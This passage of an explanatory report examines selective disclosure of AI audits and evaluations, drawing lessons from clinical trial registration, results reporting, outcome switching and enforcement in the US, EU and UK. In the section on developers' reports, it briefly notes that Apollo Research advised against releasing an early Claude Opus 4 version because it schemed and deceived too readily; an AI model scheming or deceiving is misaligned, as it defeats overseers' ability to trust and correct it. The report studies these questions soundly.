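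DCWP may become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the agency has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those used in hiring, affect employees. More staff could help DCWP uncover unpublished audits, but the study won't by itself tell job seekers which employers have them.

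### Twenty-seven private versions of a model

The clearest evidence of selective disclosure by frontier model developers concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their positions in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had been able to test several unreleased versions of a model on the site and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

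This leaderboard measures which answers people like, not whether a model meets a standard, so its scores aren't audits. But publishing the best of many scores is the same kind of selection as a vendor commissioning many audits and publishing the best one. Even if 27 versions are equally good, luck will make some score higher than others. If the scores are normally distributed around the true value, the highest of the 27 will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of one model and got different scores, which confirms that luck affects the results.

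LMArena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that it had publicly described its policy on testing unreleased models, and that such tests help developers find the version people prefer. This is a reasonable defence of the testing, since trying 27 versions and releasing the most popular is ordinary product development. If the public score then comes only from new votes on the released version, luck in the private tests won't inflate it.

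The defence is weaker when the company advertises a different version from the one it releases. Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version people could download. Meta labelled that version as experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Although the score was accurate, it could give the public the wrong idea of the released model.

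Singh and colleagues could detect and count some of the private versions, while the researchers in New York had to infer from a shortage of published scores that others existed. The Singh study therefore documents unpublished results directly, though it doesn't show that each one was bad or that the developers meant to mislead anyone by leaving it out.

### What developers' reports leave out

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a report released with the model, often called a model card or system card. Brundage and colleagues found that these reports sometimes omit the names of outside evaluators, so readers may know that an outside test took place but not whose findings to look for.

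*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released models with 183 later evaluations. The developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on subjects such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. In interviews, developers said they gave some social-impact disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

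Haste would produce many of the same gaps in disclosure as concealment. A hurried team might leave out an evaluation because nobody asked for it, whatever the result. If developers were hiding bad news, unfavourable evaluations should go missing more often than favourable ones. Checking this would require a list of the evaluations that took place and their results, which outsiders seldom have, partly because evaluators' contracts can stop them from publishing.

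Developers have also published unfavourable findings from outside evaluators. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too readily. This shows that Anthropic doesn't withhold every unfavourable evaluation. But Anthropic could add that it had worked on the problem since that early version, and a failure is easier to publish once the company can say it has dealt with it. Whether a developer publishes an unfavourable evaluation of the version it sells would be a harder test of its candour.

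## How does medicine commit researchers to reporting before results are known?

To find out how many AI audits go unpublished, researchers would need a list of audits compiled before anyone knew the results. Medicine once lacked such a list for clinical trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo, and measure what happens. In the US, the EU and the UK, the sponsor of a drug trial (the organisation responsible for it, often the drug's maker) must now usually put the trial on a public registry at about the time it begins, and post the results, whatever they are, about a year after it ends.

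### How the rules arose

For a long time, the evidence that medical researchers withheld results was as indirect as most evidence about AI audits is now. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) traces it to surveys of journals, beginning in 1959, that found improbably many studies with statistically significant results. Later surveys of authors and reviewers found that they were less likely to submit "negative" research or recommend it for publication.

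John Simes, a cancer specialist, could use a more direct method because some cancer trials were already registered. Simes (1986), in *Publication bias*, showed that including unpublished trials changed the conclusions about treatments for ovarian cancer. The published trials suggested that a more toxic form of chemotherapy helped patients live substantially longer. Across all the registered trials, the benefit was small and may not have existed, according to a statistician who had worked for Simes and described the study on the blog StatsChat (2013). Simes called for an international registry of all trials.

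Registration was still largely voluntary in June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over its antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine). Spitzer accused the company of concealing trials in which Paxil worked no better than a placebo in children and adolescents, and in some cases might have made suicidal thoughts more likely. US regulators hadn't approved Paxil for children, but doctors could prescribe it to them. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* cites a report that this was the first suit to treat suppressing negative trial results as illegal. GlaxoSmithKline settled and agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public registry, but the settlement bound only that company.

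Journal editors could reach many more sponsors. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced a policy in *Clinical Trial Registration*. Its 11 member journals, which included *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial only if it was on a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. The policy applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. The editors expected sponsors to object that registration would reveal their plans to competitors, but argued that greater public confidence in research would make up for this disadvantage.

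In 2007 the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which made registration a legal duty for many trials and required sponsors to report some results. In 2013 the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre and several organisations launched the AllTrials campaign, which asked sponsors to register every trial and report every result. The campaign included old trials because doctors were still prescribing many drugs that companies had tested before the rules existed. Detailed regulations under the Act, known as the Final Rule, took effect on 18 January 2017.

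### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a company tests a new migraine drug, not yet approved for sale, on 400 American adults, and the first patient enrols on 1 March 2027. *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), known as the Final Rule and reproduced in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets out what the company must do. It covers most controlled trials of drugs and medical devices, but not phase 1 trials, which are small, early trials that mainly test safety.

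By law, the company has until 22 March, 21 days after the first patient enrols, to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a free registry run by the US National Library of Medicine. It can therefore start enrolling patients before it registers. To publish in an ICMJE journal, however, it has to register by 1 March, the day the first patient enrols.

The entry receives a unique number, which must also appear on the cover of the trial's protocol, the written plan of its aims, design and methods. Readers can use the number to match the entry with later documents and to tell whether two papers describe the same trial. The results in the four New York reports on HireVue's tools probably came from one analysis, but readers had no such number to help them see this.

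The company then fills in about 40 fields, which cover the design, the treatment, who may take part, how many people it hopes to enrol and when it expects to finish. For each primary outcome, meaning a measure that matters most to the trial, it must name the outcome and state how and when it will be measured. In this trial, the primary outcome is the change in migraine days per month after 12 weeks. If the entry said only "migraine", the company could measure patients at four, eight and 12 weeks and present whichever result looked best. The company must give the same details for the secondary outcomes, which are pain severity at 12 weeks and quality of life after a year.

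But the fields don't include the statistical analysis. Two analysts could handle patients who dropped out differently and get different answers from the same data, and the entry wouldn't show which method the company had planned. Those details are in the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, which the company doesn't have to post until it posts the results.

Suppose the company decides in the autumn to make pain severity the primary outcome instead. The registry rule allows this. The company must update the entry at least once a year or, if it tells patients about the change, within 30 days of the ethics board's approval. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which administers the rule, keeps every earlier version public, so readers can see the original measure. They can also see when the company updated the entry, though that may be months after it made the decision.

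If the company stops the trial early, it must report this within 30 days and explain why. It must still report results for the patients it studied. An overdue result on ClinicalTrials.gov is therefore easier to interpret than one on a registry where readers have to guess why a study stopped.

Say that the last patient enrols on 7 April 2028 and reaches 12 weeks on 30 June. This is the primary completion date, when the company finishes collecting data on the primary outcome, and the results are due a year later, on 30 June 2029. The company must submit:

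- the number of people who started and finished in each group, and their characteristics
- the result for each primary and secondary outcome, labelled to show whether the company planned it or added it afterwards
- the harms that patients suffered, and deaths from any cause
- the protocol and statistical analysis plan with their amendments, from which the company may remove trade secrets
- whether any agreement restricts an outside lead researcher from discussing or publishing the results

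The last patient's quality-of-life measurement won't be ready until April 2029, so the company has until April 2030 to add that outcome. NIH posts results within 30 days of receiving them.

Because the drug is not yet approved, the company can also delay its results by certifying, before the deadline, that it intends to continue developing the drug and may seek approval. The results are then due 30 days after approval, or 30 days after the company's application has stayed withdrawn for 210 days, and no later than two years after the certification. A company that certified just before the deadline could wait until June 2031, three years after the primary completion date. It can also request extensions for good cause and, in extraordinary circumstances, a waiver, which officials must explain to Congress.

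A sponsor can ask for a delay after it has seen the results, so it can put off reporting unfavorable ones. It can't lawfully use the certification to avoid reporting them altogether.

The gap is larger for medical devices. NIH normally keeps the registration of an unapproved device's trial private until the device is approved, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting. If the sponsor abandons the device and breaks the law by never submitting results, the public may not learn from the registry that the trial took place.

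### The EU and UK versions

*Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires a drug trial in the EU to undergo scientific and ethical review and receive authorisation before it begins. The sponsor applies through an online system called CTIS, which also serves as the public registry. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023), the entry becomes public when the first country decides on the application, even if it refuses. Applications that the sponsor withdraws before a decision stay private.

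Sponsors of EU trials could once keep key documents, including the protocol, private for up to seven years after a trial ended. The agency removed that option from 18 June 2024, as announced in *Launch of revised CTIS transparency rules* (2024). For most trials beyond phase 1, the protocol is now published when authorities approve the trial, according to Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication. For phase 1 trials in adults, publication can be delayed until 30 months after the trial ends. Readers can therefore often check the planned analysis before any results exist, except for parts the sponsor has redacted.

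The regulation's chapter *Start, End, Temporary Halt, and Early Termination of a Clinical Trial* requires a summary of results within a year of the trial's end, whatever the outcome. The sponsor must also provide a version for laypeople, as the Bulgarian Drug Agency's *To the Attention of Clinical Trial Sponsors* notes. A trial normally ends with the last patient's last visit, so if the migraine trial took place in the EU, its summary would be due in April 2030, about nine months after the US deadline for the primary outcome.

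The UK made registration and reporting legal duties on 28 April 2026, when *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force. A sponsor must register a drug trial by the date it recruits the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever is earlier. If the authorities approved the migraine trial in mid-November 2026, the sponsor would have to register it by mid-February, even though no patient joined until March. A sponsor also needs new approval to change the trial's main objective, although the medicines regulator may accept some such changes based on the sponsor's own statement that they qualify for a simpler route.

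The sponsor must post a summary of results within 12 months of the trial's end and offer participants a version they can understand. The Health Research Authority's *Publishing trial results* requires the summary to be in the registry itself, so a link to the sponsor's website isn't enough. A similar rule in New York would have prevented employers from erasing an old audit by posting a new one at the same address.

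UK sponsors can ask to postpone registration or results for up to 30 months after the trial ends, for example to protect commercial information. They can renew the postponement, up to a limit of ten years after the trial ends. Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers get the first 30 months automatically. Even then, the sponsor must register a minimal record identifying the trial, the sponsor and the investigator, so the public can know the trial exists while its details remain confidential.

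### Four separate duties

A sponsor can register a trial without publishing its protocol, and can post a summary of its results without writing a paper. The table compares the legal duties for drug trials with the editors' 2004 policy.

| Duty | US law | EU law | UK law | ICMJE journals, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the trial | Within 21 days after the first enrolment | Entry appears when the first country decides on the application | By first recruitment or 90 days after approval, whichever is earlier | By the first enrolment |
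| Publish the protocol | With the results | With the decision for most trials beyond phase 1 | No duty on the sponsor | Not required |
| Post summary results | One year after primary completion | One year after the trial ends | 12 months after the trial ends | Not required |
| Publish a paper | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A company can therefore satisfy US law with tables on ClinicalTrials.gov that few doctors read. Publishing a paper in a leading journal doesn't fulfill the duty to post results, because the paper might omit a registered outcome that the tables must include. None of the four duties requires the company to publish its clinical study report, the much longer document it prepares for regulators.

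### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Registration can't make a journal publish a dull or disappointing result. In their 2004 statement, the ICMJE editors admitted that editors, like researchers, are generally most enthusiastic about trials showing that a new treatment has a large effect or is as good as an existing one. Registered reports address this by having the journal commit to publishing a study before its results are known. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and it is more common in psychology than in medicine.

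Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can ask for changes, such as a larger sample or a better measure. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. The researchers then register the plan, carry out the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether they followed the plan, explained any deviations and drew reasonable conclusions. They may recommend rejection if the work was badly done, but not because the treatment failed.

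Researchers can add analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them as such. They can then report an unexpected finding without presenting it as what they set out to test.

In a registered report, the journal agrees before the results are known to publish the study, but the researchers can still withdraw the paper after seeing them. Registered reports therefore suit researchers who fear that a journal will reject an unexciting result, but do little to stop a sponsor from suppressing one. The first round of review also delays the study, often by months.

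### Where the obligation gets its force

The editors' policy works because a sponsor has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. If it doesn't register and the drug succeeds, it can't publish the result in these journals. Most sponsors that hope to publish will therefore register, and if the drug fails, the trial is already on record. The policy also covers surgery, psychotherapy and other treatments outside the drug laws. But it gives sponsors that don't want to publish no reason to register, and a sponsor that has registered can still keep a bad result out of the journals.

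Ethics committees can impose requirements even on sponsors that never planned to publish, because a trial can't lawfully start without a committee's approval. Before the new UK law, committees approved trials on the condition that the sponsor register the trial within six weeks of recruiting the first participant, according to the Health Research Authority guide *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026). An AI company, by contrast, can usually commission an audit without anyone's permission.

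Once a trial has finished, the medicines regulator can no longer enforce reporting by refusing permission for it. Under the UK regulations, however, when a sponsor asks to begin a new trial, the regulator may consider whether it has failed to register or report an earlier one and not put this right. A sponsor that runs many trials therefore has a reason to report even the trials that fail. Failing to register or post results is also an offence, and Collett says that the regulator can issue infringement notices and may prosecute.

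Regulators have more power because a company can't sell a new drug without their approval. The US Food and Drug Administration examines the company's trial data whether or not a journal has published them. A company applying for approval must also certify that it has met the registry requirements, and knowingly making a false certification is illegal.

The need for approval gives regulators little hold over a company that has abandoned its drug. The US duty to report results originally applied only to approved products. The Final Rule extended it to unapproved ones if the trial reached its primary completion date on or after 18 January 2017. The government can enforce this duty by seeking fines and by withholding grants from federally funded researchers who don't report. The threat of a fine matters more for a company that paid for its own trial, because it has no grant to lose.

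## Did trial registration reduce selective reporting?

Medical researchers report unfavourable trial results more often than they did before registration became common. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement registration caused, because other things changed at the same time. Many researchers still register late, change their main measures without saying so, or never post their results.

### What journals left out

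A company that wants US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the FDA has a record of unpublished trials as well as published ones. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

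The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable, and journals reported only three that way. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective, on average, than the FDA's full data did.

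The 2008 study could not establish whether negative trials went unpublished because companies did not submit them or because journals rejected them. It also relied partly on the researchers' judgment of whether an article about a failed trial gave the impression of success.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

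| FDA's view of the trial, and what journals published | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, published as positive | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Not positive, published as such | 3 of 36 | 7 of 15 |
| Not positive, published as if positive | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Not positive, not published | 22 of 36 | 6 of 15 |

The share of negative trials that companies reported accurately rose from 11% among the older trials, by a slightly revised count, to 47% among the newer ones. Exaggeration of the drugs' benefits also fell. For the older drugs, the average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. For the newer ones, the figures were 0.29 and 0.24.

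The two newer trials in the third row show how a failed trial can look like a success without anyone inventing data. Neither trial found that desvenlafaxine worked significantly better than placebo. Both were published only in an article that pooled their results and didn't use the planned method to account for patients who dropped out. The abstract reported the pooled result, which was statistically significant. The separate results didn't appear until the fifth page of the results section.

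The study's list of trials also allows a rough comparison by registration. Eight of the 15 negative trials have a registry number, and journals reported six of those eight accurately. Of the seven without a number, one was reported accurately and six weren't published. Registration may have made negative trials harder to leave unpublished. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about that one drug could explain most of the difference.

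Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement. But they acknowledge that antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and bad publicity, which might have led companies to report more openly even without the rules.

### Fewer successes in large heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a sharper change. They studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all the later ones were.

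Unpublished failures like those Turner and colleagues found are an unlikely explanation here, because nearly all of the institute's large trials are published in journals. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that some of the earlier successes came from outcome switching.

The later trials offer some support for this. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure that wasn't the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results, about half of these trials could have claimed success, close to the 57% that did so before 2000.

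### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't proof

Other things besides registration changed around 2000. Doctors had become better at treating heart disease, so a new drug could add less to a patient's usual care. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials it funded, and it took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. Either change could have reduced the number of successes even if no trial had registered.

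Kaplan and Irvin could test some other explanations for the decline. For example, a benefit is harder to show against an effective older drug than against a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, from 60% before 2000 to 64% afterwards. They couldn't rule out improvements in care or unmeasured changes, and they say their study can't show that registration caused the decline.

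Timing is also a problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, and many probably registered well after they had started. Registering partway through a trial can still stop researchers from changing the main measure after they see the results, but it's a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient enrols.

A before-and-after comparison can't show how many successes there would have been after 2000 without registration. An experiment could estimate this by requiring a random half of new trials to register, but nobody could run one in practice. If the government had strictly enforced the law from a certain date, researchers could at least have compared trials that began just before that date with trials that began just after. Decker and Ottaviani (2023) say in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical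 Trials* that enforcement has been too weak for this comparison.

Another approach was to compare trials that were registered on time with trials that weren't. This largely avoids the problem that other things also changed over time, but researchers who register promptly may be more careful in other ways too.

### A pile-up just past the threshold

Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of selective reporting in p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

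Suppose a trial of a new drug gives a p-value of 0.06. The researcher tries another way of handling the patients who dropped out, gets 0.04 and reports that. This is called p-hacking. If many researchers do it, or if they withhold results that narrowly miss the threshold, suspiciously many reported p-values will fall just below 0.05 and too few just above it.

The study covered 4,810 drug trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, of which 3,604 had registered by the day they started and 1,206 had registered later. Among the trials that registered late, reported results for primary outcomes were 54% more common just inside the threshold for statistical significance than just outside it. Trials that registered on time showed no clear jump at the threshold.

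Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group. This fits deliberate or unconscious selection, since a company has less to gain from improving a result that won't decide whether its trial succeeded. The difference between the two groups remained when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor and allowed for signs of careful design, such as an independent data-monitoring committee.

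This is stronger evidence than the heart trials provide, but the test detects only one kind of selection. A sponsor that registered on time and then withheld its results altogether could not be detected from the p-values. Most sponsors in the registry are missing from the analysis because only 43.5% of the relevant trials had posted any results, and only 9.5% had posted an exact p-value that the study could use. Different research teams can also run trials for the same sponsor, and the more scrupulous teams may be the ones that register on time.

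Not every study finds an effect. Decker and Ottaviani cite Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015), who found no evidence that the medical journals' registration requirement had changed publication bias.

### Does registration weaken the influence of whoever pays?

AI companies usually pay for their own audits, so it matters whether registration limits the advantage a sponsor gets from funding a trial. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured that advantage by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. The drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in only one.

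Oostrom collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics going back to 1969. On average, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Differences in dose, trial length and patients' characteristics, which companies could have chosen to favour their drugs, explained almost none of this gap.

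Selective publication seems to explain much more. Companies were considerably more likely to publish a trial if their own drug had done well. Oostrom used data on 77 unpublished trials to estimate how much the sponsor's advantage would shrink if the record were complete. The estimate was about 50% or about 90%, depending on how many other trials were assumed to be missing. Both figures are rough because they assume that the trials nobody can see are similar to the unpublished ones researchers have obtained.

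The sponsor's advantage was smaller after 2005, when journals began to require registration. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. The two comparisons overlap, since the registered trials took place about ten years later on average. Congress passed its reporting law in 2007, attitudes to secrecy were changing, and the advantage kept falling through those years. Oostrom says it's difficult to separate the effect of registration from these other influences.

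Registration didn't make all the results available, either. Oostrom's collection, which runs to 2015, contained results for only 23% of the 163 relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010.

### Registration without a detailed plan

A registration can be so vague that it hardly limits what researchers do later. Evidence about this comes from economics, where researchers can register an experiment with or without a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses they will test and how. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 statistical tests from 314 articles in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had registered 83 of the studies before completing them, and 44 of those had a plan.

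Registration alone made no visible difference. Brodeur and colleagues estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones if the study was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't. Among registered studies, the ratio was 1.38 with a pre-analysis plan and 2.09 without one.

Many registrations were vague enough that researchers could still choose among many measures. For example, a registration might name "health outcomes" as the main measure instead of "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the results in the registered articles were for measures that the registration hadn't mentioned.

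The finding about plans is tentative. Brodeur and colleagues hadn't included it in their own pre-analysis plan and describe it as exploratory. It rests on 44 articles with plans and 39 without, and the researchers had chosen whether to write one. In a separate test of results close to the 0.05 threshold, studies with plans looked better than registered studies without them, but no better than unregistered studies. The advantage also might not last if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers who don't write them now might write poor ones.

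Decker and Ottaviani did find a difference in medicine, where few registry entries contain a full analysis plan. This may be because medical registries require sponsors to name their primary outcomes, and a drug trial usually has only one or two. The economics articles contained about 51 tests each, so a short registry entry would leave far more of the analysis unspecified.

### Measures that change between the plan and the paper

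A registered plan can expose outcome switching only if somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes an Oxford project of the same name that did this for five leading medical journals. The team checked every trial as it appeared and wrote a correction letter to the journal whenever the reported outcomes didn't match the planned ones.

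The project checked 67 trials, and 58 of them prompted a letter. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the articles omitted 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. The journals had publicly endorsed standards for correct reporting. But the project counted secondary outcomes as well as primary ones, so the totals include many changes that would matter little to a patient. They also don't show that 58 trials had replaced their main measure.

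A more recent study, *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies* by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, looked at primary outcomes only. It was presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress and used a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024, from all fields of medicine. The study counted a trial as registered on time if it was registered no more than 30 days after it began.

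| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| Registered on time, primary outcomes matched | 37 |
| Registered on time, primary outcomes differed | 24 |
| Registered on time, but the paper or the entry was too unclear to compare | 8 |
| Registered late | 27 |
| No registration, none mentioned, or another trial's number | 34 |

Only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) were both registered on time and reported with their planned primary outcomes. Late registrations typically came 632 days late, by which time many researchers could have seen some of their data. Twenty-four of the trials that weren't registered on time appeared in journals whose instructions required timely registration.

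The sample is small and one researcher checked it, so the true figures could differ by several percentage points. Still, more researchers now seem to register on time. Cristea and colleagues report a rate of 53% in their sample and cite an earlier estimate of 21% for trials published between 2005 and 2017.

There is no sign of similar progress on outcome switching. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. Cristea and colleagues found such a discrepancy in 35% of the trials registered on time. The 27 studies used different methods and got very different results, so the small rise probably doesn't reflect a real change.

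Some discrepancies have good explanations, such as a measuring device that proved unreliable or too few patients returning for the last appointment. But when a paper doesn't mention a change, readers can't judge it unless they look up the registry entry.

Journals could check the registry themselves, but this has proved difficult. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined 181 trials in five psychiatry journals that required registration before a trial began. Twenty-one were never registered, and 61 were registered after they started. Giving reviewers the registration details may not be enough either. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes an experiment in which journals sent these details to peer reviewers, with no detectable effect on discrepancies.

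### Results that never arrive

Estimates of how many results are missing depend on where researchers look. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished collecting their main data between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had posted a summary of their results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years, usually in a journal article.

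The most recent figure for trials with a legal duty to report comes from a 2026 FDA analysis. Of the studies that were very likely to fall under the US law and were past their deadline, 29.6% had submitted no results, Clinical Trials Arena reports. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined, so it's unclear from the figure whether compliance is improving.

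On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. It asked them to comply voluntarily. Not all of them had necessarily broken the law. The trade publisher Citeline notes that the reminders also seem to have gone to sponsors who had a valid reason for delay or whose results officials were still checking.

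The FDA can do much more than send reminders. It first sends a "Pre-Notice", which gives the sponsor a chance to comply, then a formal Notice of Noncompliance, after which it can seek a fine of more than $10,000 a day. But it has rarely gone beyond Pre-Notices. By the spring of 2026 it had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*.

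The FDA issued its first formal notice about 14 years after Congress passed the law. When Decker and Ottaviani checked in April 2023, it had issued four and hadn't fined anyone. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned it to penalise sponsors that break the rules, but the FDA refused to promise fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

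A company deciding whether to post a bad result would therefore have had little reason to fear a fine. About 70% of the trials in the FDA's analysis had still submitted results, which suggests that sponsors have other reasons to comply. Some want to publish in journals or seek approval for a drug, and large companies and universities often employ staff to follow such rules.

### Naming the sponsors that are late

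A registry records when each trial finishes, so anyone can work out which results are overdue. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued for openly auditing whether trials report their results and holding individuals to account. The World Health Organization had just called for every trial to report its methods and results, but Goldacre thought a statement alone wouldn't achieve this.

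The FDAAA TrialsTracker, named after the US law, automatically uses public registry data to identify trials that have missed their legal deadline and adds up the fines the government could have charged. In their 2022 study, Turner and colleagues cited a total of more than $5 billion, none of which the government had collected.

Other trackers apply stricter standards than the law does. For October 2020, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials with no results on the US registry more than 13 months after their main data were complete. The tracker classed only four of them as legally required to post results there. It didn't yet reflect a February 2020 US court ruling that extended this requirement to many older trials, so the true number was probably higher.

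Counting all 1,468 trials in a tracker can embarrass universities that have broken no law, but counting only four leaves out most of the missing results. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a public dashboard, meant to give a fuller picture, that shows how each of Germany's university hospitals performs on seven practices in registering and reporting trials.

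The petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines led the FDA to list its Pre-Notices on a public dashboard, so sponsors are now named at the warning stage. It's harder to show that naming sponsors makes them report. A university that posts ten overdue results after appearing on a tracker may have done so out of embarrassment, or because it had already hired someone to clear the backlog. To tell which, researchers would need to compare it with similar universities that no tracker had named.

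Trackers also depend on what sponsors enter in the registry. If a sponsor never registered its trial, the software has no deadline to check, and a sponsor that posts incomplete results on time can look fully compliant. COMPare's team had to read each paper to find the switched outcomes.

### Trials of medical AI

Some AI systems already fall under these rules. If a company tests whether its software helps doctors find tumours, and the software counts as a medical device, the company may have to register the study and report its results, as with other device trials. Wang, Xiu and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Clinical Trials in the Field of Healthcare*, found 1,725 AI-related trials on ClinicalTrials.gov by March 2022 and noted problems with how the results were reported.

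*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 842 AI studies that finished between 2010 and 2023. It originally reported that 5.5% had posted results in the registry within three years. Many of the studies had finished less than three years earlier and still had time to report, so the paper's *Correction* gives separate figures for the 316 that finished before 2021.

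| Results within three years | All 316 studies | 136 trials | 74 randomised trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the registry | 7.0% | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| In a journal | 16.5% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| In either | 20.6% | 30.1% | 36.5% |

These rates are much lower than that of the California trials, 58% of which had reported results somewhere within two years. Different search methods may explain part of the gap. The California researchers searched by hand, while Maru and colleagues searched for articles by registry number and AI-related terms, so they would have missed an article that left these out of its title, abstract and index entries.

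Most of the AI studies were probably not legally required to post results. More than half of the 842 observed patients without assigning them to a treatment, and only 59 involved a product that the FDA regulates. Of those 59, 24% had posted results in the registry within three years, compared with 4% of the others. The legal requirement may explain some of that difference, though companies seeking approval for a product may also run better-organised studies.

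*Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether AI studies that reported results gave the same ones in the registry and in journal articles. The researchers found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases and were alarmed by how often articles understated harm to patients. Only 101 of the 1,106 completed AI studies in their registry data had published any results, according to Informa Connect's *Study raises transparency concerns about clinical trials involving AI*.

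He and colleagues also found that only 1,863 of 28,248 articles on AI in medicine gave a trial registration number. Many of the others wouldn't have needed one, such as those that tested software on stored scans. But a hospital that relies on an article without a registration number to choose a diagnostic tool has no registered plan to compare it with, so it can't tell whether the developer tried the software on five sets of scans and reported only the best result.

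## What goes into a pre-registered audit plan?

A useful audit plan has to be specific enough to prevent the auditor from choosing among measures after seeing the results. Vague registrations in economics leave researchers free to do this, and a vague audit plan would too.

### The PREP-Eval protocol

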